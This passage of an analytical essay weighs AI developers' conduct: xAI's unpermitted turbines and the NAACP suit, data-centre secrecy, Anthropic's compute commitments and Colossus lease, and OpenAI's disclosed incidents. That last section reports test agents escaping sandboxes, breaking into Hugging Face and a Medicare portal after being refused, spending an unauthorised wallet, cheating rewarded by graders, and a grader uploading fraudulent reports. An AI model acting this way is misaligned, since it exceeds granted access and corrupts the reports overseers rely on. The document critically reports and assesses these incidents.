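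By September, Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the government's request. The government treated the delay as a refusal and appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. According to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026), Brown considered the appeal premature, and the Fifth Circuit declined to pause her case, which does not decide the appeal.

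Brown ruled on 19 October that the government could join the case but not end it. Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*, quotes her reasoning that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the Act. Four days after the ruling, the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking Brown to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection. The filing, described in Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), largely repeats the argument she had just rejected.

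On 30 October, Brown denied xAI's request to dismiss the case. xAI had argued that the NAACP had no right to sue, that such citizen suits are unconstitutional, and that its turbines are exempt as mobile sources. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she rejected all three arguments. Mississippi's air pollution plan adopts the federal rules, and she found that the plant is not a mobile source under those rules.

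| Question | What the October rulings decided |
|---|---|
| May the federal government join the case? | Yes |
| May it end the case against the NAACP's wishes? | No |
| May the NAACP sue? | Yes |
| Are the turbines exempt as mobile sources? | No |
| Did xAI violate the Clean Air Act? | Not decided |
| Must the turbines stop? | Not decided |
| How large a fine, if any, should xAI pay? | Not decided |

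The ruling on mobile sources hurts xAI most because it removes the company's main legal defence, at least in Brown's court. But judges decide such requests on the facts as the plaintiff alleges them, so the NAACP still has to prove its facts, including how much the turbines can emit. xAI can also appeal later. Brown's summary of her reasons refers only to mobile sources, so xAI may still argue that temporary turbines are exempt on some other ground. SELC's lawyers already call the site an "illegal power plant", and they may be right, but no court has yet ruled that it is illegal.

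### How strong is the evidence of harm?

The NAACP's emission estimates have risen with the number of turbines. It first estimated 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for 27 turbines, then 2,508 tons for 33. In a later version of its injunction request, it estimated the site's emissions at about 26 times those of a conventional gas plant nearby. By November, the alleged total was more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

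These figures come from a plaintiff, and the earlier ones describe what the turbines could emit, not measured emissions. Nitrogen oxides are well known to irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form smog. Daniel Cohan, an engineering professor at Rice University, told Scientific American that dozens of turbines in one place can produce very high levels of them. He added that xAI burns more gas than it needs to, because portable turbines waste heat that a modern plant would use to make more electricity.

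It is harder to show that the air got worse. SELC cites a study of NASA satellite data that found 3 per cent more nitrogen dioxide over the Memphis area after xAI arrived, with peaks in late 2024. Weather or traffic could cause a change of that size, so the finding would be more convincing if nitrogen dioxide had stayed level in similar cities. The study also concerns Colossus 1, so it isn't evidence of what happened in Southaven.

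In February 2026, SELC released a study by Empower Analytics, which estimated that fine particles from xAI's planned Southaven plant would cause tens of millions of dollars in health damage. The study assessed a plan for more than 40 turbines, which matches the permanent plant, not the temporary turbines in the lawsuit. Because the estimate is a forecast, it cannot show that anyone has fallen ill.

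Taylor Logsdon, who lives near the Southaven plant, put up three air monitors at her home. A preliminary analysis found that fine particles exceeded the EPA's daily health standard about a third of the time over four months. That is worrying for her family whatever the cause, but the monitors cannot identify the source. The area also had other pollution. The American Lung Association failed both Southaven's county and the neighbouring one that includes Memphis for their number of high-ozone days. The Memphis county's grade covered 2022 to 2024, mostly before xAI arrived. Linking Logsdon's readings to the turbines would require measurements from before they started, or evidence that the readings rise when the wind blows from the plant.

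xAI denies causing any violation of air standards. In a court brief described in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), it points out that the area officially meets federal standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. It also cites monitoring data and expert modelling. This is a fair answer to the claim that the turbines have already made the air illegal to breathe, but not to the claim that they needed permits. The permit rules that the NAACP relies on exist for places where the air still meets the standards, to keep it that way. The law also requires a company to do the modelling before it builds, when the results can still change the design.

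The noise is much easier to trace. The acoustics firm Roland, Woolworth & Associates reported in March that low-frequency noise from the plant could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on distance. Logsdon says it keeps her children awake despite a $7 million sound wall. Residents have sued over lost sleep and falling house prices. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that the companies want the court to throw out several of the claims.

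It is often unclear who paid for this research. SELC does not say who funded the satellite study or the one by Empower Analytics, and Scientific American does not say who commissioned the noise report. SELC was fighting xAI's permit when it released the Empower study, and xAI cited its own modelling to defend itself in court. Neither the Empower study nor xAI's modelling should be trusted as much as a study by a neutral body.

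There is good evidence that the plant disturbs its neighbours and can emit large amounts of a harmful pollutant, but only weak evidence that it has made anyone ill. The risk alone can justify a charge of negligence in the everyday sense, but a claim that xAI has damaged people's health needs stronger evidence.

### Whether it pays to skip the permit

The first 27 turbines could generate 495 megawatts. Cleanview, a firm that tracks the energy industry, estimates that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At the lower figure, 495 megawatts would bring in about $5 billion a year, or $13.6 million a day.

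The NAACP is asking for fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The total depends heavily on how a court counts violations:

| Way of counting | Maximum fine for a year | Share of a year's revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One continuing violation | $45 million | 0.9% | About 3 days |
| One violation for each of 27 turbines | $1.2 billion | 25% | About 90 days |

The fine is a minor business expense under the first count, but would be a serious one under the second. xAI has to pay for chips, gas, staff and interest out of that $5 billion in revenue. If it kept 20 per cent as profit, it would make $1 billion. The larger fine would exceed that profit, while the smaller one would take less than a twentieth of it.

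Comparing the fine with a full year's revenue also overstates what xAI gained, because a company that waits for a permit loses only the revenue from the period of delay. Mississippi took 55 days to approve the permanent plant after xAI applied. A delay of that length would have cost xAI about $750 million in revenue. Designing and installing pollution controls might have taken much longer, which would have increased the loss.

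A company deciding whether to wait would also consider how likely it is to be fined. If xAI had estimated a one in five chance of the $1.2 billion fine, its expected cost would have been about $245 million, well below the revenue from those 55 days. Maximum fines are also rare. Under section 113(e) of the Clean Air Act, a judge must consider the company's good faith, which helps xAI because it had the state's approval. The judge must also consider how much the company gained by breaking the law, which would weigh against xAI.

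An injunction is a bigger threat to xAI than most of these fines. xAI told the Fifth Circuit that without the turbines Grok would "effectively cease to function", that it would lose billions of dollars, and that a shutdown would also affect other developers, including Anthropic, which leases capacity at Colossus. xAI has a strong incentive to exaggerate, but an order to switch off 495 megawatts would cost it as much in lost revenue in four days as the smaller fine would in a year. This may explain why the government and xAI tried so hard to end the case before Brown could rule on an injunction.

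A company interested only in money could sensibly have skipped the permits, especially while neither the state nor the federal government wanted to enforce them. None of this proves that xAI reasoned this way.

### Could xAI rely on the regulator?

xAI's best defence is that it asked the regulator and got a clear answer. Brown herself found that the state had "fairly notified" the company of its position, although she said the court was not bound by it. The state still maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. William Jerome, a Southaven alderman, put the defence most bluntly: "So are they unpermitted? Yeah, but they're not illegal."

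The state's view that no permit was needed deserves real weight. Most people would not call a homeowner irresponsible for building a porch after the planning office said no permit was necessary, even if a judge later disagreed. If the state misread its own rules, it deserves much of the blame. Regulators were also counting the turbines themselves, so there is little sign that xAI hid the size of the plant from them.

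xAI's reliance on the exemption became harder to excuse once the EPA cast doubt on it in January 2026 and xAI kept adding turbines. In February, the NAACP sent xAI a formal notice that it intended to sue. xAI added six large turbines in March and dozens more by July. The NAACP argues that the six alone would have required a permit. Its emissions estimates support this, rising by about 800 tons when the six arrived, more than three times the permit threshold.

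The defence is therefore fairly good for the 27 turbines of 2025 and much weaker for the 42 that followed. Even for the first group, the NAACP's threat to sue in Memphis had already shown xAI that the exemption was open to challenge. Large companies also know that a state's approval may not protect them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* that a win for the NAACP would confirm that private groups can still sue after a state agency has signed off.

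xAI looks more reckless than negligent in adding those later turbines. It knew there was a serious chance that it was breaking the law and exposing its neighbours to pollution without the required controls, and it expanded anyway. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustified. xAI can cite the state's continuing approval and the military's need for Grok. These might justify keeping existing turbines running, but they are less convincing as reasons to more than double the number while a court was considering whether any of them were legal.

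### Care for the neighbours

Suppose Brown eventually decides that xAI needed no permits. Logsdon's children would still have trouble sleeping.

Local officials have good reasons to want the project. Mississippi's governor calls xAI's expansion, worth more than $20 billion, the largest private investment in the state's history. Southaven's mayor expected more than 100 jobs and about $60 million in extra revenue for the city, the county and the schools. He estimated that by 2028 the city's share would equal nearly a quarter of its main operating budget. In Memphis, 25 per cent of the property tax from xAI's facilities, up to $100 million, will go to projects near two of the company's sites. The Memphis mayor says xAI never asked for the tax breaks that companies there usually negotiate.

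A defender could also turn Hand's formula against the critics. If SELC's own study puts the health damage at tens of millions of dollars, and waiting would have cost hundreds of millions in revenue, then waiting was not worth it. This is a serious argument, but it has several problems:

- The study covers only fine particles, so it leaves out smog and lost sleep.
- Revenue overstates what xAI would have lost by waiting.
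- Waiting was not the only precaution available. xAI could have fitted better pollution controls to the temporary turbines or chosen a site further from homes.
- The people who breathe the exhaust are not the people who earn the revenue. Most of them never agreed to the exchange, and the tax money pays for public services, not for soundproofing Logsdon's house.

The last problem is more troubling because, as Stanciuc reports, about 94 per cent of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black. KeShaun Pearson, who leads a local campaign against pollution, says that companies treat communities like his as "the path of least resistance". Speed is a more innocent explanation for the location. Musk has said that xAI looked for an empty factory because a new building could take two years, and it found one in an industrial part of Memphis. But old industrial sites are often close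 to people who already breathe bad air, so a company that chooses sites for speed can burden the same communities without intending to.

xAI could have taken more care to communicate with residents at almost no expense. The first public sign of the turbines in Southaven came in November 2025, when residents began to complain about the noise. Jerome had signed a non-disclosure agreement that stopped him from discussing the project until xAI announced it. He now advises other towns to put data centres far from houses. Local news reports say that hundreds of people came to the hearing on the permanent plant and that nobody from xAI spoke.

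Krystal Polk owns a house across the road from the plant, on land her great-great-grandparents bought. When the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, was planning a gas plant in the area years earlier, its staff visited her family several times to explain the project and hear their concerns. She says xAI never came to the door. A visit would not have delayed Colossus 2, so the company cannot blame its hurry for this, as it can for the missing permits and the noisy machines.

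## What a compute build-out shows about a developer

Critics use a company's compute build-out (the construction and leasing of data centres, chips and power supply for AI) to judge how it handles risks they can't see, because outsiders can rarely watch a developer test a model but can photograph its turbines from the air. Southern Alliance for Clean Energy's *xAI Brings the “Move Fast and Break Things” Mindset to Memphis* (2025), for example, attributes both xAI's turbines without pollution controls and the danger of losing control of AI to a habit of putting speed before reflection. It notes that Brent Mayo, who led the Memphis project, spoke of a "maniacal sense of urgency".

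### From permits to model tests

The reasoning is that a company that cuts one corner will cut others. This is plausible when one person sets the priorities. Musk decides how fast xAI builds and can also decide how long to delay a model's release for testing. Employees in any department who see colleagues praised for starting work before the permits arrive will learn that he values speed.

But different people install turbines and test models, and the two jobs involve different risks. An executive could consider a few months of extra smog a minor harm but find it intolerable for a model to help someone make a biological weapon. That executive would be treating local residents badly but might still be careful with models.

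The shortage of electricity also pushes every developer towards burning gas on site. Costa Samaras, an engineering professor, told Scientific American that companies go as fast as possible because each day offline costs them revenue. According to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), companies plan 177 gigawatts of gas plants to supply data centres directly, enough for 65 per cent of American homes. The project also estimates that on-site gas will provide about a quarter of the power Anthropic has contracted for, mostly from inefficient turbines and engines. Anthropic has the best grade on the AI Safety Index and xAI has one of the worst, so burning gas on site is a poor sign of whether a developer is careless, though burning it without permits might be a better one.

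How much more depends on the likelihood ratio, here how much likelier careless developers are than careful ones to skip permits. The odds that a developer is careless, multiplied by this ratio, give the new odds. Suppose an observer starts out 30 per cent sure that a developer is careless with its models, then learns that it ran turbines without permits. With invented figures:

| Careless developers that would skip permits | Careful developers that would skip permits | Likelihood ratio | New chance that the developer is careless |
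|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 56% |
| 75% | 60% | 1.25 | 35% |

In the first row, the odds rise from 30:70 to 90:70. In the second, the power shortage has pushed most careful developers into skipping permits too, so the discovery barely changes the observer's odds.

It would also be a mistake to count the same haste several times. If the missing permits, the fast construction and the secrecy around it all follow from one decision to hurry, the chance of carelessness may still be close to 56 per cent. Treating them as three separate signs, each with a ratio of 3, would give a combined ratio of 27 and raise that chance to 92 per cent.

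To find the true ratio, researchers would have to record which developers ran power plants without permits, and have people grade the same developers' model testing without knowing which ones those were. They should compare sites with similar power shortages and state laws, since Mississippi told xAI that it needed no permits and another state might have required them.

The small number of developers would still be a problem. Suppose the researchers found that three of four careless developers had skipped permits, compared with two of eight careful ones. The careless developers' rate would be 3 times the careful ones'. If one of those three turned out to have a permit, and one more of the careful eight turned out to lack one, the ratio would fall to 1.3. Older industries could supply larger samples. For example, researchers could check whether carmakers that break pollution rules also recall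 more cars for dangerous faults.

Musk's other companies provide a little evidence that his management is part of the reason for the missing permits. Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024) reports that Texas fined both SpaceX and his tunnelling business for discharging water without permits, and that California cited Tesla for 33 air quality violations. A shortage of power for data centres cannot explain those cases. It would help to know how often similar companies commit such violations.

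For xAI, we also have more direct evidence, such as its release of Grok 4 without the test results it had promised. Someone who already knows this learns little more about xAI's models from the turbines. Construction is most useful as evidence when a developer reveals almost nothing about its testing.

### Speed as a boast

In September 2024, Musk announced that xAI had built Colossus 1 in 122 days. Under the heading "Ludicrously Efficient", xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis* also claims that the job took four months when others had said it would take 24.

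The claim is roughly right for the first stage. Satellite images in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* show construction starting on 24 April 2024, and Epoch estimates that about 100,000 chips were running by 2 September, 131 days later. Those chips used about 139 megawatts, compared with 340 for the finished site. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis say xAI did in six months at Colossus 2 what took OpenAI, Oracle and Crusoe 15 months at their site.

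Speed is evidence of carelessness only if the company gained it by skipping precautions. xAI saved some time by moving into an empty Electrolux factory, which harmed nobody. It saved more by running turbines instead of waiting for the grid, which did some harm to the neighbours. OpenAI's longer schedule doesn't show that it took more care, because a slow builder can also be careless.

Hurrying may also have hurt xAI. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, recounts a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Epoch AI lists three kinds of Nvidia chip at the site. Better planning might have avoided the problem, but chips improve so quickly that any company expanding a site over a year could end up with a mix of chips.

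### Secrecy agreements

Yolanda Cooper-Sutton, the Memphis councilwoman whose district includes Colossus 1, learned about the project from the evening news on 5 June 2024. The city's mayor already knew, and officials at the local utility had signed non-disclosure agreements. The machines were running within three months.

*How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes similar secrecy around an Amazon project near Tucson, Arizona. The newsroom Wisconsin Watch found it at a Meta site in Wisconsin, in an investigation carried by the broadcaster WPR, and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen reports it at Amazon's campuses in Louisiana.

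| Site | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memphis, Tennessee | xAI | Some council members heard about the project only on the day of the announcement |
| Beaver Dam, Wisconsin | Meta | Officials in a city of 16,000 kept the project quiet under secrecy agreements |
| Shreveport, Louisiana | Amazon | Officials hid the details for months, until the governor announced the deal |
| Near Tucson, Arizona | Amazon | County officials were bound to silence, and a leak revealed the company's name |

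Kainz reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that local officials had signed such agreements in most of them. A study in Virginia found them in 25 of 31 localities. If nine in ten careless developers and eight in ten careful ones use these agreements, learning that xAI used them raises the probability that it is careless from 30 per cent to only about 33 per cent.

The companies say they need to hide their plans from competitors. Secrecy also saves them money, because landowners charge more once they know who is buying. These reasons explain why a company would keep a negotiation secret from rivals and sellers, but they are weaker grounds for stopping elected officials from telling voters about a project before the important decisions are made. Five officials in different counties told Kainz that the agreements had prevented them from informing their constituents. The practice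 may therefore be wrong, even though it does little to show which developer is worst.

Observers learn more when a developer gives up secrecy agreements than when it uses them. In March 2026, Microsoft said it would stop asking local governments for these agreements, but Google, Amazon and Meta later declined to do the same, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*. Microsoft had a selfish motive, since secrecy has begun to turn towns against data centres. Its rivals had the same motive and refused, so the decision does distinguish Microsoft from them, at least in how it treats local people.

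### The unfinished water plant and the energy pledges

When xAI came to Memphis, it promised to build a plant that would clean municipal wastewater to cool its computers. This would have reduced its demand on the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. Wittenberg and Willson (2026), in *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms*, report that work began in October 2025 and stopped abruptly in April 2026. Musk said xAI had to finish its second data centre first.

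xAI probably meant to keep the promise when it made it. By the mayor's account, the company had already put tens of millions of dollars into the ground, and the project manager had a warehouse full of custom equipment waiting. It may have misjudged the price. The utility's chief says he told xAI at the outset that the plant would cost about $200 million, while xAI hoped to build it for $80 million.

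This is better evidence than the secrecy agreements because it resembles a pause pledge. In both cases, a company makes a sincere but expensive promise, then finds that keeping it would interfere with the next expansion. In Memphis, xAI chose the expansion. The city had no binding agreement and could buy back the land only if construction had not begun. xAI has since said that work could resume in early 2027. Wastewater Digest reports that the original engineering team has gone, so the company must first assemble a new one. If construction does resume on time, it will be fair to criticize xAI for delaying the project, but not for breaking its promise.

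The water plant suggests that xAI is unreliable about costly promises, but it does not clearly show that xAI is less reliable than its rivals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened their pause pledges.

In March 2026, xAI also signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, a voluntary promise by AI companies to "build, bring, or buy" the power for their data centres and pay for related grid upgrades. The pledge has no enforcement mechanism. It is meant to protect households from higher bills, so a company could keep it while generating all its power with gas turbines. Signing it is therefore no evidence of how much a company cares about air pollution.

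Anthropic has promised to cover any increase in consumers' electricity prices that its American data centres cause. The promise is specific, but electricity prices rise for many reasons, and outsiders can check it only if Anthropic publishes how it calculates its share of an increase. The promise also doesn't cover emissions, and Better Data Center Project found no direct commitment by Anthropic to renewable energy in the United States.

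### Whether buying more compute hastens danger

Some critics object to the build-out even where it has the required permits and the neighbours are happy with it. Training stronger models takes enormous computing power, so more chips could bring dangerous abilities sooner and leave less time to learn how to control them.

In an OpenAI essay of February 2023, Altman used a related argument to defend moving quickly. He wrote that reaching human-level AI soon might be safer because there would be less of a "compute overhang", meaning a stock of chips that a new discovery could suddenly put to use. Suppose the first AI able to do a researcher's job needs 1,000 chips to run. If developers own a million chips when it arrives, they can run 1,000 copies at once. If it arrives later, when they own ten million, they can run 10,000 copies on the first day, and progress could suddenly become much faster.

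A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was discussing plans to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. Critics thought this contradicted the argument that it was safe to hurry because chips were scarce, since the plan would make them plentiful.

Altman's defenders can reasonably reply that more chips do not create an overhang if developers use them as soon as they arrive, because abilities would then grow without a sudden jump. Abilities would still grow faster, however. Defenders can also reasonably say that Altman may give more weight than his critics do to the people whom advanced AI could help soon, but this differs from the argument OpenAI had published. The plan suggests that OpenAI's stated safety reasoning did not guide its leader's largest ambitions. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI tests models, and a report of fundraising talks does not show that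 any factory was built.

Whether a data centre adds to the danger depends partly on what it is for. Andy Masley, who worries about advanced AI but often defends data centres against environmental criticism, argues that developers train their most capable models at perhaps a dozen campuses, so blocking other sites would mostly make AI slower and more expensive for users. He cites an estimate by Arvind Narayanan that a year-long ban in one state would delay AI progress by about five to ten hours. Masley also thinks that huge, visible campuses could help governments see where the riskiest training happens.

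This is a good reply to anyone who treats every new data centre as a step towards catastrophe. It is less reassuring about a frontier developer's total compute purchases, because customers' payments help fund further training and a company can often move chips between serving customers and training. A developer that wants credit for restraint could publish how much of its new capacity it will use for training, and what it would do with the rest if governments limited the pace of development.

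### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic's purchases have also led to a charge of financial recklessness. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) describes the company's filing for its planned public share sale. About $214 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or can be terminated, which leaves roughly $682 billion that is harder to escape. A week later, an amended filing raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion falls due within a year of 30 September 2026.

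Critics can argue that Anthropic has promised to spend vast sums on compute before knowing whether customers will want it. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes an earlier version of the company's prospectus on its contract with Google: "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Forlini (2026) warns in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that infrastructure costs could hobble the company.

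Anthropic answers that having too little compute is the greater danger. It tells investors that demand for advanced AI will probably exceed supply, and that the availability of compute will be the main limit on its growth. The payments are also spread over almost two decades. Investors can read the filing and refuse to buy, so those who buy accept the risk to their money, whereas Southaven's residents were offered no such choice. But Anthropic wants to sell its shares, so it has a motive to be optimistic about demand.

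The more serious concern is that these contracts reduce Anthropic's freedom to stop. In an invented example, a developer earns $8 billion a month, pays $6 billion for compute and spends $1 billion on everything else. It finds a dangerous flaw in its newest model, and withdrawing the model would cut its monthly income to $5 billion. If it could reduce its compute bill to $3.5 billion, it would still make a profit of $500 million a month. If it had to pay the full $6 billion, it would lose $2 billion a month until it solved the problem.

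The second developer has a much stronger reason to decide that the flaw is tolerable. In September, Amodei said that building AI too fast is reckless and asked for limits on the pace. Anthropic's suppliers will expect payment whether or not those limits arrive. Anthropic might reply that it needs the compute to serve existing customers during a slowdown, and that a company without enough compute would have no influence on other developers. Both points may be right, but they would be more convincing if its largest contracts let it postpone payments during a safety pause.

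### Renting Colossus

Anthropic's agreements with xAI are easier to leave than most of its other agreements, but they have attracted more moral criticism. Anthropic announced in May 2026, in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1. A SpaceX filing two weeks later showed that the deal also covered capacity at Colossus 2. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower payments at first, and either side may withdraw on 90 days' notice, according to the passage of the filing that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces.

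Google has also bought capacity from xAI. By November, rent from Anthropic and Google made up more than half of SpaceX's income, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Masley said of the Anthropic lease, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center." His criticism carries some weight because he usually argues that critics exaggerate the harm data centres do. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Masley and agrees that the choice looked very bad, though he accepts that Anthropic was desperately short of compute.

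Ketan Joshi concludes in *Why Anthropic’s ultra-dirty deal shouldn’t surprise you at all* that Anthropic does not care about pollution and only manages its image better than its rivals. As evidence, he points out that in 2025 the company urged the government to set targets for new gas projects, and that it publishes no formal figures for its energy use or emissions. He also dismisses the 30-megawatt solar farm beside Colossus 1, which he expects to replace less than 2 per cent of the gas.

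Joshi also argues that Colossus is "the norm, not the exception", because a database of 1,358 data centre projects lists 184 with larger greenhouse gas emissions than the xAI facility. But that places Colossus among the worst 14 per cent. His claim is better supported for fine particles, since more than 800 of the projects emit more of them, although many of those projects have not been built. If Colossus were typical, renting it would be weaker evidence about Anthropic in particular and stronger evidence about the whole industry.

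The case for the lease begins with Anthropic's customers, who faced strict usage limits because of a compute shortage, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes tighter limits at the busiest hours while Google and OpenAI competed for the same customers. Under the lease, Anthropic was to get more than 220,000 chips within a month, whereas its deal with Amazon would bring nearly a gigawatt by the end of 2026, and its capacity from Google and Broadcom would only start to arrive in 2027.

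Colossus 1 had also changed since 2024. xAI had removed the turbines that its permit didn't cover almost a year before Anthropic signed, and it would be unfair to blame Anthropic, as a new tenant, for earlier pollution. Colossus 2 is harder to defend because it ran on the disputed turbines in Southaven, and the NAACP had sued over them in April. Anthropic cannot claim it didn't know, because the accusations against xAI were already national news.

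Someone else may well have rented the space, since Google was also buying, but that does not excuse Anthropic for renting it. The lease would be easier to defend if it had moved chips from a careless developer to a more careful one, but Musk said that xAI had already moved Grok's training to Colossus 2 before it rented out Colossus 1. The deal therefore gave Anthropic more compute without taking much from Grok, and it gave xAI's owner $1.25 billion a month to spend on anything, including more chips for Grok. Any defence of Anthropic as the careful company at the frontier has to account for this help to a developer that received a failing grade in the AI Safety Index.

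Anthropic did not install the turbines, so it bears much less of the blame than xAI, but it bears some for what it could have asked for. Musk publicly reserved the right to take the chips back if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity, while Anthropic's announcement contains no condition about permits, pollution controls or the water plant. A local campaigner put the cost of finishing that plant at $100 million, less than three days of Anthropic's rent. Paying that much rent, Anthropic could reasonably have insisted that the plant be finished, and so could Google, which had other data centres to fall back on.

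Anthropic has a fair excuse for staying at Colossus 2 for the first few months, because leaving at once would have cut off paying customers. The excuse weakens as its other computing capacity arrives, since Anthropic can give notice at any time and leave 90 days later.

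## Accidents, misuse and how companies respond

An accident can reveal more about how a developer runs its models than a construction site does. But it does not prove by itself that anyone was irresponsible. Careful hospitals lose patients, and a company that runs its models billions of times will see rare failures that a smaller one never meets. To separate bad luck from bad practice, observers ask five questions about an incident:

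1. Could the developer have foreseen it?
2. What safeguards were in place?
3. How quickly did the developer find out?
4. Whom did it tell, and when?
5. What did it change afterwards?

A developer's foresight and safeguards help show whether it was negligent before an incident. How quickly it discovered the incident indicates how well its monitoring worked. Its response after that matters most to a charge of recklessness, because by then it knew about the danger.

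### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026).

By 16 October, OpenAI had published accounts of 19 incidents in which its models did things that their developers had not authorised and would not have wanted, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI took months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another, a model spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given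 it.

The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of past training and test runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after that, and the Australian government was mostly responsible for this last delay.

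The harm was small. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the data "not particularly sensitive", and that the government said the agent reached no personal information. That was partly luck, because an agent that broke into a different portal might have found patients' records.

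OpenAI could have foreseen such trouble, because its rival Anthropic had already reported in the system cards for several models that agents broke rules. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said that models had improved faster than the company expected, but also that there were things it could change internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI accepts that it lacked sufficient security controls to catch the incidents, and many security experts say that basic controls would have prevented many of them.

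The monitoring was also incomplete. In the hospital data case, the model's written reasoning repeatedly raised the question of whether its actions were ethical, so OpenAI's own records contained a warning. But an automated grader, a second AI model that scored the work, did not consistently flag the behaviour. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, thinks similar graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which would make models more likely to cheat again. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring for misalignment to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations.

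ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic's models had also escaped a test environment, and that both companies largely blamed small operational mistakes and tasks so hard that the models cheated. This makes the incidents weaker evidence that OpenAI is unusually careless, but it does not show that either company took reasonable care, since a whole industry can be negligent.

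The 29 days OpenAI took to report the Medicare breach after documenting it are harder to excuse than the 54 days before. The portal's weakness remained open in the meantime, and a criminal could have found it too. OpenAI had many runs to review and may have needed time to confirm what had happened, but a short early warning would have taken almost no effort.

OpenAI also delivered the notice poorly. It sent the notice to Services Australia's address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. That address is sensible for a researcher reporting a weakness, but a company whose own system has broken into a government computer should also telephone someone senior. To its credit, OpenAI explained the weakness and offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

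### The 2026 pauses and new rules

Besides apologizing, OpenAI paused part of its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI set out the resulting rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

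During the second pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power companies make. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous for AI will be difficult.

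These changes are good evidence that the company took the incidents seriously, because a pause sets a developer back against its rivals. They also address the likely causes, internet access and weak monitoring. But the September escape came after the August pause, so the first round of fixes was not enough. On 6 October, a few days after training resumed, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation.

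"Negligent" is therefore a fair description of OpenAI's containment and monitoring in May and June. Recklessness is harder to establish for those months, because OpenAI apparently did not know what its agents were doing. The case for recklessness is stronger after July, when OpenAI knew its containment had failed and continued some training, although it also added safeguards and stopped twice.

### Grok's sexualised images

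The Grok case concerns misuse, in which people deliberately get a model to do something harmful. At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began telling Grok to alter ordinary photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok's account posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted any realistic picture of a person in revealing clothing, so not all 3 million were pictures of real people who had not consented.

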